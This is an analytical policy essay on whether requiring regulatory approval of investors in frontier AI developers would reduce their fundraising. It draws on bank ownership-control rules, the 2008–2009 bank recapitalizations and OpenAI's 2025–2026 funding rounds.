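# Whether vetting the owners of frontier AI developers would choke their fundraising

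## What ownership vetting is and how it could reduce funding

Ownership vetting is a legal requirement that investors get a public authority's approval before taking a stake above a set size in a company or gaining control of it. Governments mostly apply it to firms whose failure or misuse would hurt many people besides their shareholders. Banks are the standard example, and in Europe insurers, investment firms and clearing houses come under similar rules. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI and Anthropic, are mostly not subject to such rules.

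These developers raise very large sums from outside investors as part of a wider boom. *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (IANS, 2026), a news report on work by the Congressional Research Service, says AI-related investment is projected to exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. An obvious objection to vetting the developers' owners is that it would choke off their funding. The effect would depend on how the vetting works, which investors it deters, and who replaces them.

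### From threshold to decision

Vetting usually starts when an investor reaches a set percentage of the shares or votes, commonly 5, 10 or 25 percent. Investors could easily dodge a percentage alone, so many laws also cover controlling influence, which is power over a firm's management or policies. An investor may have this power without a majority of votes. It might come from a board seat, a veto over the budget or a supply contract that the firm cannot do without. British financial law uses the related idea of "significant influence". Mondaq's *FCA and PRA issue joint guidelines on prudential assessments for acquisitions* explains that an investor can gain control in this sense with a stake below the percentage threshold. For casinos and bookmakers, the Gambling Commission's *Change of corporate control* similarly defines a controller as anyone who holds 10 percent of the shares or votes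 in a licensed operator or its parent, or a smaller holding that brings significant influence.

An investor who is about to meet the trigger files a notice with the authority, which applies a fit-and-proper test covering the investor's honesty, competence, finances and sources of money. The European Central Bank (ECB) applies a version of this test to buyers of large stakes in banks. The ECB's draft *Guide on qualifying holding procedures* (2022) starts with the buyer's reputation, followed by the reputation, knowledge, skills and experience of the people who would run the bank. To check sources of money, bank supervisors exchange information, where necessary, with the authorities that police money laundering, under the rules in Better Regulation's *Assessment of proposed acquisitions or increases of qualifying holdings* (2021).

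The authority then approves the stake, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. Conditions are an ordinary part of the process, and RegAlert's *Prudential assessment of acquisitions and increases in control* summarises guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority on how it imposes them. Approval covers the stake the investor applied for, and a later increase can require a new notice.

Investors could still avoid vetting by splitting a large stake among friends, so these laws contain a rule on acting in concert, which treats investors who agree to use their holdings together as one. Under the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Guidelines on the prudential assessment of acquisitions* (2016), supervisors judge case by case whether people are acting jointly, and if so add up their holdings. Three funds that hold 4 percent each and agree on how to vote therefore count as holding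 12 percent, and all three must file where the threshold is 10 percent. *Prudential assessment of acquisitions and increases in control* (2024), a statement by Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also covers indirect controllers, the people who control the entity that holds the shares. Both rules would matter for AI companies because venture investors commonly buy through partnerships and pooled vehicles.

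A passive stake, at the other end, is a shareholding without the votes, board seats, information rights or contracts that would let its holder steer the firm. A law may give such stakes a safe harbor, a rule that exempts them from filing for approval if they meet stated conditions. The Federal Reserve's control rules for American banks work partly this way. How much funding a safe harbor preserves depends on its drafting. If seeing the company's monthly accounts disqualifies an investor, many who consider themselves passive will not qualify.

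### Which laws reach the owners of AI developers

No statute in the United States or the European Union requires anyone to pass a fit-and-proper test to own a frontier AI developer. Some owners face investment screening, in which governments review acquisitions and stakes on national security grounds. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investors' deals, while Britain's National Security and Investment Act covers large stakes in AI companies whatever the buyer's nationality. An American fund or cloud company could buy a fifth of an American developer without any authority having to approve its honesty, competence or sources of money.

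New York has come nearest, with a disclosure rule. Its governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The ownership clause appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did so in the preceding five years. The threshold rises to 50 percent if the company or its ultimate parent trades on a stock exchange, so most listed developers would have nobody to name. The state gains no power to object to anyone on the list. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid assessment, which is trivial for companies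 of this size, but the ban on operating without a statement has more force.

A federal bill would copy the clause almost word for word. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, keeps the thresholds of 5 and 50 percent, requires renewal every year and raises the penalty to $10,000 a day. It would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill would also apply something like a fit-and-proper test to the private bodies that assess the largest developers. They would need a federal license, and to get one they would have to report their funding sources and demonstrate independence from the AI industry. The sponsors' account, Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists no power to approve or refuse a developer's owners.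 It describes the bill as displacing state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but not on vetting owners, so a state could arguably still enact such vetting.

The other main proposals of 2025 and 2026 concern models, permits or public ownership. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would create a new federal agency and pause advanced development until the agency has rules in place. Wilkins, in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026), describes the result as a permit system. The permit would go to the developer, whoever owned it. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would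 change who owns the companies it covers without vetting the owners. IANS reports that these companies would give half their equity to a public fund and the government would receive votes and board seats.

The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would test owners indirectly. It would require licenses to export advanced chips to countries of concern. According to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026), it would exempt "trusted United States persons" that keep ownership and control within the country and meet ownership standards. A developer shipping chips to its own data centers abroad might then turn down a large foreign investor to keep the exemption, even though no authority had refused that investor.

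OpenAI has its own arrangements from its 2025 restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit that controls the company must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control. The attorney general may hire experts to study the deal at the nonprofit's expense, but the memorandum does not give the attorney general a right to approve it. The company also needs the nonprofit's written consent before it creates most kinds of new shares that vote on directors, which lets a private board restrict influence over the company. Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

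Scholarly and policy writing has the same gap. Ball (2025) and a co-author describe the key debate in frontier AI policy as one between rules for models and rules for their uses, which leaves out owners. The closest proposal comes from Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), who recommend in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* separating cloud computing from the businesses built on top of it, and suggest that government might license entry into parts of the industry. Depending on how a legislature drafted it, this separation could bar cloud companies from owning AI developers at all, with no case-by-case review. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) instead treats asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds as a possible check on developers, since they can refuse to fund them. Because no statute or prominent bill proposes a full fit-and-proper regime for the owners of AI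 developers, any estimate of its effects has to come from comparable cases.

### Four ways vetting can cost a developer money

The most visible way vetting could reduce funding is refusal, where the authority finds an investor unfit and blocks the investment. A count of refusals will probably understate the lost funding, because investors who expect a refusal never file and companies in a hurry never approach those investors. The count can also overstate the loss, since a rejected investor may return with a smaller or passive stake.

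Vetting delays money even from investors who would be approved. European and British law gives bank supervisors 60 working days to decide, roughly twelve weeks, and the period starts only when the file is complete. A developer that spends $1 billion a month and waits three months for an investor's money has to find $3 billion elsewhere in the meantime. The company's value may also change a lot between signing and approval, leaving one side regretting the price. A developer with a choice will favor investors who can pay at once, so part of the effect of delay is to change who invests without changing the total raised.

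Some investors would pass the test and could wait for the result, but would dislike what they had to reveal. A fund may have promised its own backers confidentiality. A wealthy family or a foreign state may not want an American agency to trace its money. New York's disclosure rule will test a milder form of this from January, because it requires disclosure without any risk of refusal. If investors in private developers start keeping their stakes just under 5 percent, that would be evidence that disclosure alone changes behaviour. It would be weak evidence about vetting, because a vetting authority looks into much more than an owner's name.

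Finally, vetting can burden investors after approval. An approved owner may have to report regularly, ask permission before buying more shares, accept limits on its dealings with the company or promise support if the company gets into trouble. A pension fund might find these duties tiresome, but they could defeat the purpose of the investment for a strategic investor, which also sells to, buys from or competes with the developer. For example, a cloud company that buys shares partly to win a computing contract will reconsider if the contract needs a regulator's consent.

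### When a loss of investors becomes a choke

To say that vetting would "choke" fundraising is to make a claim about quantities, and a simple formula sets out which ones:

Shortfall = the sum, over investor classes, of (money supplied × share deterred) × (1 − share replaced by others)

The classes are groups of investors likely to react to vetting in similar ways, such as venture funds, strategic investors and sovereign funds (investment funds owned by states). Money supplied is what a class would have invested without vetting over a period such as a year. The share deterred is the fraction of that money that the rule keeps away by refusing investments, delaying them, requiring disclosure or imposing duties. The share replaced is the fraction of the lost money that other investors put in soon enough for the developer to use it. If a class would have supplied $10 billion, vetting deters 30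 percent of it, and other investors replace two-thirds of the lost money, the shortfall from that class is $1 billion.

A rough measure of choking is the total shortfall divided by what the developer would have raised without vetting. There is no natural cut-off, but a 2 percent loss would be a nuisance, while losing a third would probably force a developer to cancel training runs or data centers.

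The replacement term has a large effect on the estimate and is the hardest part to measure. It is unlikely to stay constant as the gap grows. Investors who wanted a larger allotment can replace one who drops out of a popular round, but when several classes of investors withdraw together, the same substitutes are left to fill all the gaps, and each dollar they invest can fill only one. Investors also watch each other, so the loss of a well-known lead investor may drive away followers whom the rule does not cover. A regulator's approval may reassure others who would have stayed out.

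Vetting could make capital more expensive without causing a shortfall. Suppose a developer wants $10 billion, and the investors whom vetting deters would have valued the company at $500 billion, counting the new money. If the remaining investors value it at $400 billion, the developer has to sell 2.5 percent of itself instead of 2 percent to raise the same sum. Its existing shareholders are worse off, but it can buy as many chips as before, so the shortfall is zero. A shortfall arises when the remaining investors cannot or will not supply the full sum in time at any price the developer would accept. A higher price of capital can still lead to a shortfall, because founders and existing shareholders may prefer to cut spending rather than sell at a steep discount or give up control. An estimate of what share of the lost capital other investors would replace therefore has to state the price at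 which they would replace it.

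## Bank recapitalization after 2008 and the Federal Reserve's control rules

American banks offer the hardest test of the worry that vetting owners cuts off funding. After 2007 they had to recapitalize quickly, or raise new equity to replace capital lost, while the law discouraged companies from owning a large stake in a bank.

### What controlling a bank costs the owner

Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company. It has control if it holds 25 percent or more of any class of voting shares, if it can choose a majority of the board, or if the Federal Reserve finds after a hearing that it has a controlling influence. According to *Federal Reserve Policy Statement on Equity Investments in Banks* (2008), by the law firm Simpson Thacher, the company must then meet capital rules for its whole group, file extensive reports, submit to Federal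 Reserve examinations and accept limits on its other activities, particularly in real estate.

Private equity firms had the most to lose. They pool outside investors' money in funds to buy companies, which they sell some years later, so many own the kind of commercial businesses that the Act is meant to keep from controlling banks. *Federal Reserve Issues Policy Statement Liberalizing the Restrictions on Minority Investments*, a memo from the law firm Willkie, reports that buyout firms had avoided controlling banks largely because control would have restricted their other investments.

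The source-of-strength doctrine also requires a controlling owner to be ready to put more money into the bank if it gets into trouble. A private equity fund has a fixed amount of money, which it must spread over several companies and eventually return to its investors, so it cannot easily make an open-ended promise to one of them. Simpson Thacher warned that the doctrine would be an "insurmountable obstacle" for most funds if the Federal Reserve read it as requiring such a promise. Even an existing bank holding company might hesitate to buy a bank, because if that bank later needed help from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the FDIC could charge the cost to the company's other banks.

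The Federal Reserve defended these duties by arguing that whoever profits from running a bank should also support it when it loses money. Minority investors usually want to cap their losses, and in return they have to accept limited influence.

The bank regime is therefore harsher than ownership vetting needs to be. A fit-and-proper test could avoid restricting the investor's other businesses, and most of the deterrence in banking came from the rules that apply to owners after approval. If those rules did not choke off bank capital, a fitness test for the owners of AI developers looks less threatening to fundraising. However, banks had a government ready to supply the money, and AI developers may not.

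Investors responded by keeping their stakes small. An investor with less than 10 percent of a bank's votes needed no approval under a companion law, the Change in Bank Control Act. The Federal Reserve presumed that a company with between 10 and 25 percent had a controlling influence if the bank was publicly traded or the company was its largest holder. An investor could rebut the presumption with passivity commitments, promises to the Federal Reserve not to try to influence the bank's dividends, lending, prices, personnel or branch hours.

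A letter of June 17, 2008 from the chief counsel of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which then regulated savings banks, or thrifts, shows how carefully investors designed such a stake (Bowman 2008). A group of private equity funds wanted about 17 percent of a thrift's parent company, counting their preferred stock as if they had converted it into common stock. The terms barred them from converting past 9.9 percent, and they could sell the surplus only in restricted ways, such as a wide public offering or private lots of no more than 2 percent. They also kept their investment below 25 percent of the company's equity and took one of ten board seats. Bowman confirmed that the funds did not have to file for approval. However, this confirmation came more than nine weeks after their first request, dated April 11, and a safe harbor saves little time if investors need a letter to be sure they qualify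 for it.

### The change of September 22, 2008

The Federal Reserve loosened its limits in a policy statement on September 22, 2008, while Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were reorganizing as bank holding companies. The main changes for an investor who wanted to avoid control were these:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Votes an investor could hold with a board seat | Under 10 percent, or under 15 percent in some cases where another investor held more | Up to 24.9 percent |
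| Total equity, voting and nonvoting together | Up to 24.9 percent | Less than one-third if the investor has under 15 percent of the votes; otherwise still under 25 percent |
| Second board seat | Generally none | Allowed if the seats are in proportion to the stake and make up no more than a quarter of the board, and another bank holding company controls the bank |
| Contact with management | Promises not to try to influence the business | Free to argue for a merger, new managers or other changes, without threatening to sell shares or start a proxy fight |

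Simpson Thacher explains that an investor's equity percentage is the cost of the investment divided by the sum of that cost and the bank's existing equity. For a bank with $10 billion of existing equity, the old equity limit allowed an investment of about $3.3 billion, and the new one allows about $5 billion. An investor willing to accept less than 15 percent of the votes could therefore invest about 50 percent more.

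A noncontrolling investor still could not hold a veto over hiring executives, entering new lines of business, raising capital or merging, though it could receive limited financial information. Its business dealings with the bank also had to remain limited. The Federal Reserve would look at the size of these dealings, whether they were non-exclusive and on market terms, and whether the bank could end them without penalty. It reasoned that a major supplier, customer or lender can influence a bank by threatening to end the relationship, especially if it also holds a large block of votes.

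The statement did not settle how the Federal Reserve would treat investor clubs, in which several funds each buy a stake small enough to avoid control and together supply a large sum. If the Federal Reserve decided that five funds with 9.9 percent each formed a single company, it would attribute 49.5 percent to each of them. The statement also did not address "silo" funds, which are separate funds that private equity firms set up to hold a bank in the hope of keeping their other funds outside the regulation. A post on DealLawyers.com, *Noncontrolling Investments in Banking Organizations* (2008), described clubs and silos as arguably more important than the issues the Federal Reserve had addressed.

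Lawyers disagreed about how much money the change would bring in. WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Issues Guidance on Noncontrolling Investments in Banking Organizations* mentions an expectation that new capital would enter the banking system. Simpson Thacher thought the statement would not fundamentally change private equity's position, because most of the old restrictions remained.

### Where the capital came from

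*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, May 2009), better known as the stress test, provides the best measure of how much capital the large banks lacked. Supervisors estimated that the 19 largest bank holding companies could lose about $600 billion over two years in a recession deeper than forecasters expected. Ten of the 19 would fall short of the capital target by a combined $185 billion, measured from the end of 2008. By the time the results came out, asset sales, restructured capital and better earnings than the supervisors had assumed had already covered $110.4 billion, leaving the ten companies to raise $74.6 billion by early November.

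The Federal Reserve (2009) announced on November 9 that nine of the ten had filled their capital gaps. The tenth, the lender GMAC, turned to the Treasury's rescue program for the car industry. The ten had issued $39 billion of new common equity or other eligible securities, which covered roughly half of the total gap. They had also gained $9 billion by selling businesses and portfolios, and converted $23 billion of preferred stock into common stock. A conversion brings in no cash, because an existing investor only swaps a safer claim for one that absorbs losses earlier.

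Most of the buyers were probably dispersed public shareholders. A year after the program, Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, reported in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2010) that nearly all the companies that needed capital had raised it in the public markets, through new issues or voluntary conversions. The 19 companies together added more than $200 billion of common equity in a year. An ordinary buyer in a public offering acquires far less than 10 percent of a large bank and so needs no approval.

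The November figures do not separate out large minority stakes. These stakes accounted for at most the $39 billion that the ten companies raised through new issues, and for much less if Bernanke's description is right.

The government provided more than any of these sums. In May 2009 the Treasury held $216 billion of preferred stock in the 19 companies, nearly three times the remaining capital gap. It had also promised capital to any of them that could not raise it privately. Most had repaid the government by May 2010. Public money supported the banks while private investors stayed away, and stock-market investors then supplied much of the capital. Other sources eventually replaced any money the control rules kept out of the largest banks, but without the Treasury's support the replacement might have come too late.

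### Three large investments

In April 2008 the private equity firm TPG led an investment of about $7 billion in Washington Mutual, a large savings bank. Nearly all of TPG's $2 billion went into preferred stock without ordinary voting rights, according to Washington Mutual's *Form 8-K* (2008). This stock would convert into common stock at $8.75 a share once shareholders consented and an antitrust waiting period ended. TPG could nominate one director and send one observer to board meetings. Other institutions, including several of the bank's largest shareholders, invested the remaining $5 billion or so without board rights.

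TPG signed on April 7 and the investors completed the funding on April 21, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *TPG in Leading $7 Billion WaMu Recapitalization* (2008). The SEC's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2008) confirms that TPG was still waiting for the approvals it needed to convert its shares. If the conversion had not happened by June 30, the preferred stock would earn dividends at 14 percent a year, rising in steps to 17 percent, so a long delay would cost the bank money. An investor can provide cash immediately and receive its votes later, which removes much of the harm of a slow approval.

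TPG invested in Washington Mutual quickly but still lost its stake. According to the Office of Thrift Supervision's *OTS Fact Sheet on Washington Mutual Bank* (2008), depositors began to leave in large numbers on September 15 and withdrew $16.7 billion. Regulators seized the bank on September 25. Private Debt Investor's *TPG loses remaining $1.3bn stake in WaMu collapse* describes the loss as one of the largest that any private equity firm had publicly disclosed.

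Mitsubishi UFJ, Japan's largest bank, faced a fuller review when it agreed on September 29, 2008 to invest $9 billion in Morgan Stanley. Under the original terms, announced that day (Morgan Stanley, 2008), Mitsubishi UFJ would pay $3 billion for 9.9 percent of the common stock and $6 billion for convertible preferred stock with a 10 percent dividend, which together would amount to 21 percent of the company after conversion. The Federal Reserve approved the application one week later, on October 6, for reasons given in the Federal Reserve Bulletin's *Legal Developments* (2009). The Federal Reserve found that emergency conditions existed and waived public notice of the deal. In return, Mitsubishi UFJ promised not to seek a controlling influence, to take no more than one board seat and to limit its business with Morgan Stanley.

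Mitsubishi UFJ was easy to vet in a week because it was already a regulated holding company with American subsidiaries, and the Federal Reserve had its examination records on file. A private fund with undisclosed backers would have taken longer to vet, even in an emergency.

The deal also nearly failed because Morgan Stanley's shares fell 58 percent in the week after the approval. That cut its market value to $10.3 billion, and Mitsubishi UFJ pressed for new terms, according to The Independent's *Mitsubishi closes $9bn investment in Morgan Stanley*. When the deal closed on October 13, Morgan Stanley announced that the whole $9 billion had gone into preferred stock paying 10 percent. The American government had reportedly offered to support the investment. Passivity commitments made during the crisis could evidently be revised later. In 2011 the Federal Reserve allowed Mitsubishi UFJ to convert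 its preferred stock, which raised its holding of common stock to 22 percent, and to appoint a second director, according to The Japan Times' *Fed clears MUFG's Morgan stake* (2011).

Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, chose a structure that left regulators little to approve. On September 23, 2008, it agreed to buy $5 billion of Goldman Sachs preferred stock, which paid 10 percent a year and came with warrants to buy $5 billion of common stock at $115 a share within five years (Goldman Sachs, 2008). RNZ's *Buffett to invest $US5b in Goldman Sachs* (2008) put the potential stake from the warrants at roughly 9 percent, just below the 10 percent at which approval could have been required.

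Goldman Sachs had planned to sell at least $2.5 billion of common stock to the public alongside Berkshire's investment. A day later it sold about $5 billion at $123 a share, as Goldman Sachs' *Berkshire Hathaway Invests $5 Billion, Receives Warrants for Further $5 Billion* (2008) reports. Public shareholders invested about as much as Berkshire, on worse terms. Buffett's name may have attracted them, which would fit the idea that a well-known lead investor attracts others, but one offering is not enough to prove it.

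### Control rules or fear of losses

Investors had two reasons to avoid banks in 2008 and 2009, the Federal Reserve's control limits and the fear of losses, and the timing helps to separate them. The Federal Reserve relaxed its limits in September 2008, yet private investors still had little confidence in the banks early the next year. Fundraising revived after the stress test results came out in May 2009. The test did not change the control limits, so they cannot explain the revival. Bernanke's explanation is that investors had feared large losses and had also been exceptionally unsure how large they would be. The published estimates narrowed that uncertainty. The government's promise of capital and an economy that did better than the test's scenario must also have helped.

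Mitsubishi UFJ's renegotiation supports the same conclusion. It already had regulatory approval when it asked for safer terms, so only the falling share price can explain the change. Private equity firms had also seen another firm lose its investment in Washington Mutual within six months of a deal that no regulator had delayed.

Private equity was in any case too small to cover the capital shortfall at the largest banks. Ten investments the size of TPG's would have totaled $20 billion, about a ninth of the $185 billion that the ten companies lacked at the end of 2008.

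A percentage threshold applies to smaller investments as a company's value falls. At the price agreed in September, Mitsubishi UFJ could have put $3 billion into Morgan Stanley's common stock and stayed under 10 percent. At the market value two weeks later, about $1.1 billion of new shares would have reached the same percentage. Control rules therefore restrict investment most when a company is weak and most needs large investors. An AI developer raising money at a very high valuation is in the opposite position, at least while the valuation holds.

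The rules could have done real damage to smaller banks, which Bernanke noted have fewer ways to raise capital than large banks and tend to rely on retained earnings. They could not easily turn to thousands of public shareholders, and an investor prepared to rescue one might well want to replace its managers, which means taking control. The Federal Reserve received numerous proposals from private equity investors for regional and community banks and approved many of them over two years. Some of these brought in new management as well as money. This is evidence that the rules did not cut off investment entirely, but settling the question would require knowing how many investors looked at the duties of a holding company and never applied.

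The control rules probably reduced the total capital raised by the largest banks only slightly and pushed large investors toward preferred stock, nonvoting shares and stakes just under a threshold. They may have substantially reduced the capital raised by smaller banks, and the approvals alone are not enough evidence to rule that out.

### The 2020 control rule

The 2008 statement left investors uncertain, because a finding of controlling influence still depended on all the facts of a case. Manatt's *Passive-Aggressive* quotes the Federal Reserve's acknowledgment, when it proposed a new rule in 2019, that investors often found it difficult to ensure that a stake would count as noncontrolling. Passivity commitments had added to the confusion. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* describes the result as a patchwork that left some companies unsure when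 a minority stake would amount to control.

The Federal Reserve adopted its final rule, *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), on January 30, 2020. The rule sorts investors into tiers by their share of the votes and limits nine kinds of relationship with the bank, with stricter limits for larger voting stakes. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Final Rule for Determining “Control”* (2020) explains that an investor that exceeds any limit for its tier is presumed to control the bank.

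The rule's tiers set lower limits on business dealings between an investor and a bank when the investor holds more votes. Covington's *The Federal Reserve's Final Control Rule* (2020) puts the limit at 5 percent of the bank's revenues or expenses for an investor with 10 to 15 percent of the votes, and at 2 percent for one with 15 to 25 percent. Investors can check these figures before signing, whereas previously they had to ask whether regulators would consider the relationship material. The final rule also revised the 2008 limits on total equity, which the 2019 proposal had kept, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Final Rule Provides a Clearer Path for Investors*.

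The Federal Reserve expected the rule to have no major impact on the banking industry, even though it was meant to help investors. This suggests that the lack of clarity had inconvenienced investors more than it had stopped them. Clearer limits also don't make control itself more attractive. Squire Patton Boggs observed in *Federal Reserve Bank Updated Rule and a Clearer Path for Investors* (2020) that many investors in banks still structured their stakes to avoid control, and that the rule removed some but not all of the uncertainty. The firm added that the Federal Reserve had invited investors bound by old passivity agreements to seek relief from them.

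The Federal Reserve's handling of applications came up again in 2026 during a wider review of its regulations. According to its *Regulatory Developments*, the Fed held an outreach meeting in Washington on March 26 and invited views on many subjects, including applications and reporting.

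## OpenAI's funding rounds of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI is a private company and depends on far fewer investors than the large American banks, which could sell shares to the public in 2009. Three companies supplied about 90 percent of the money in its largest round. OpenAI's fundraising has also depended on public officials before. In 2025, half of a $40 billion commitment was conditional on a restructuring that two state attorneys general were reviewing.

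### SoftBank's 2025 commitment and the attorneys general

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, signed that commitment on March 31, 2025, at a valuation of $260 billion for OpenAI before the new money. It planned to pass up to $10 billion of the investment on to co-investors. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out two payments. The first, $10 billion, was due in April whether or not OpenAI restructured. The second, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI restructured by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026, and $10 billion if it didn't.

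SoftBank cared about the restructuring because it affected what its money would buy. OpenAI's business was then a limited liability company under a nonprofit, whose rules set how much investors received and in what order. SoftBank's first payment bought rights that would turn into preferred shares once OpenAI had replaced those rules, and then into common stock if the company went public.

Attorneys general supervise charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI, so the restructuring had to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated. They had some effect on the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the company, reversing its earlier plan. In October, both offices completed their reviews and OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit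 company with a stated public mission. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the restructuring also needed Microsoft's approval, so the wait cannot all be attributed to officials.

SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its investment in OpenAI on December 26, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). It had paid $7.5 billion in April. Co-investors put in $11 billion, $1 billion more than planned, bringing the total to $41 billion. SoftBank ended up with about 11 percent of OpenAI. The contract had scheduled the second payment for December, so the reviews did not put it behind schedule.

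This is decent evidence that a very large investment can survive a wait of several months for an official decision. The two sides provided for the decision in their contract and moved part of the money at once, much as TPG gave Washington Mutual cash before TPG could convert its shares. Under the contract, OpenAI would have lost $20 billion and kept the other $20 billion if the attorneys general had blocked the restructuring.

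The episode is much weaker evidence about vetting. The attorneys general were reviewing what OpenAI proposed to do with a charity's interests, not whether SoftBank was fit to own part of an AI developer, so we can learn little from it about investors who would withdraw rather than reveal their backers or accept duties after approval. It is also a single deal that went through.

SoftBank also had an unusually good reason to be patient. Its price stayed tied to a $260 billion valuation while OpenAI's value rose, and by February 2026 new investors were paying a price based on $730 billion. Mitsubishi UFJ, whose investment in Morgan Stanley was losing value, was less patient. Delay probably does a developer little harm in a rising market but a good deal in a falling one.

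An ownership threshold would probably have applied to SoftBank's December payment, which bought about 7.5 percent of a company worth $300 billion including the new money. SoftBank's stake appears to have risen from about 3.5 percent to about 11 percent, passing 5 and 10 percent in one step. SoftBank paid nearly nine months after signing. If it had filed promptly, a regulator with the 60 working days that European bank supervisors have could have finished well before December.

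### The $122 billion round

OpenAI announced its next round on February 27, 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists $110 billion in new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from SoftBank and $30 billion from the chipmaker NVIDIA. OpenAI (2026) reported that the round had grown to $122 billion by its close on March 31, valuing the company at $852 billion including the new money. The extra $12 billion came from Microsoft, Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund MGX and about two dozen other institutions, along with more than $3 billion from individuals who invested through banks.

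The $122 billion was a total of promises, and the three largest investors paid over several months:

| Investor | Commitment | Terms | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $35 billion depended on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone | Complete by October 2, 2026 |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | Three equal tranches, or instalments, on fixed dates that a listing could bring forward | $10 billion each on April 1, July 1 and October 1, 2026 |
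| NVIDIA | $30 billion | Paid in instalments | Last $10 billion paid by October 2, 2026 |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports Amazon's condition, and SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives SoftBank's terms. Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) gives the dates of SoftBank's payments. ifeng's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, gives the status of the other payments. OpenAI had not gone public by October, so either it had reached the milestone or Amazon had agreed to pay anyway.

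A slow approval does less harm when an investor pays in tranches. Suppose SoftBank had needed approval for the whole $30 billion and had filed a complete application on the day it signed. A review lasting sixty working days would have ended in late May, so the April tranche would have arrived about seven weeks late and the other two on time. OpenAI had an unused bank credit line of about $4.7 billion, which would have covered almost half of the delayed $10 billion. Amazon's $35 billion, more than SoftBank's entire commitment, already depended on events unrelated to any regulator, and OpenAI had accepted that uncertainty.

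A fit-and-proper test would probably have examined how SoftBank raised the money for its share. SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes a short-term loan facility of $40 billion. SoftBank drew $10 billion from it on the day it paid the first tranche, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It funded the third tranche with bonds. ifeng's *软银完成对OpenAI最后一笔投资，300亿美元承诺全部到位* (2026) cites Reuters as calling them the largest corporate issue of high-yield bonds ever. High-yield bonds pay more interest because lenders see more risk of default.

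A supervisor would want to know whether SoftBank's debts could force it to sell its OpenAI shares quickly, though none of this suggests that SoftBank is unfit. SoftBank's policy is to keep its net debt below 25 percent of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35 percent in an emergency. Those holdings include its OpenAI shares, so a fall in OpenAI's value would raise the ratio. A supervisor might approve such an owner on condition that it borrow less, and a buyer that relies on loans could then have to buy fewer shares.

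### The November 2026 round

OpenAI returned to investors in September 2026, seeking up to $30 billion, and found them warier. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reported that OpenAI wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion and investors offered $1.2 trillion. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, puts the original request at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI settled for a valuation of $1.25 trillion and reduced its target to $20 billion.

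OpenAI received the first $11 billion on November 6, with up to $9 billion more to follow, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). On November 12, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the total had reached $15 billion. The first part of the round has therefore closed, but the latest reported total was still $5 billion short of the reduced target.

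Sina's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* (2026) reported that a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates, including MGX, had promised several billion dollars and would be the largest investor, while SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing several hundred million. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) confirmed that SoftBank and MGX took part. SoftBank's contribution was far smaller than the $30 billion it had just finished paying.

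No vetting law contributed to the shortfall. Kommersant's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, attributed the weak demand to cooling interest in AI and a sell-off of technology shares after poor results from Google, Amazon and Intel. If a vetting law had taken effect in the summer, its critics could easily have blamed it for the shortfall. A developer's announced target is therefore a poor estimate of what it would have raised without vetting.

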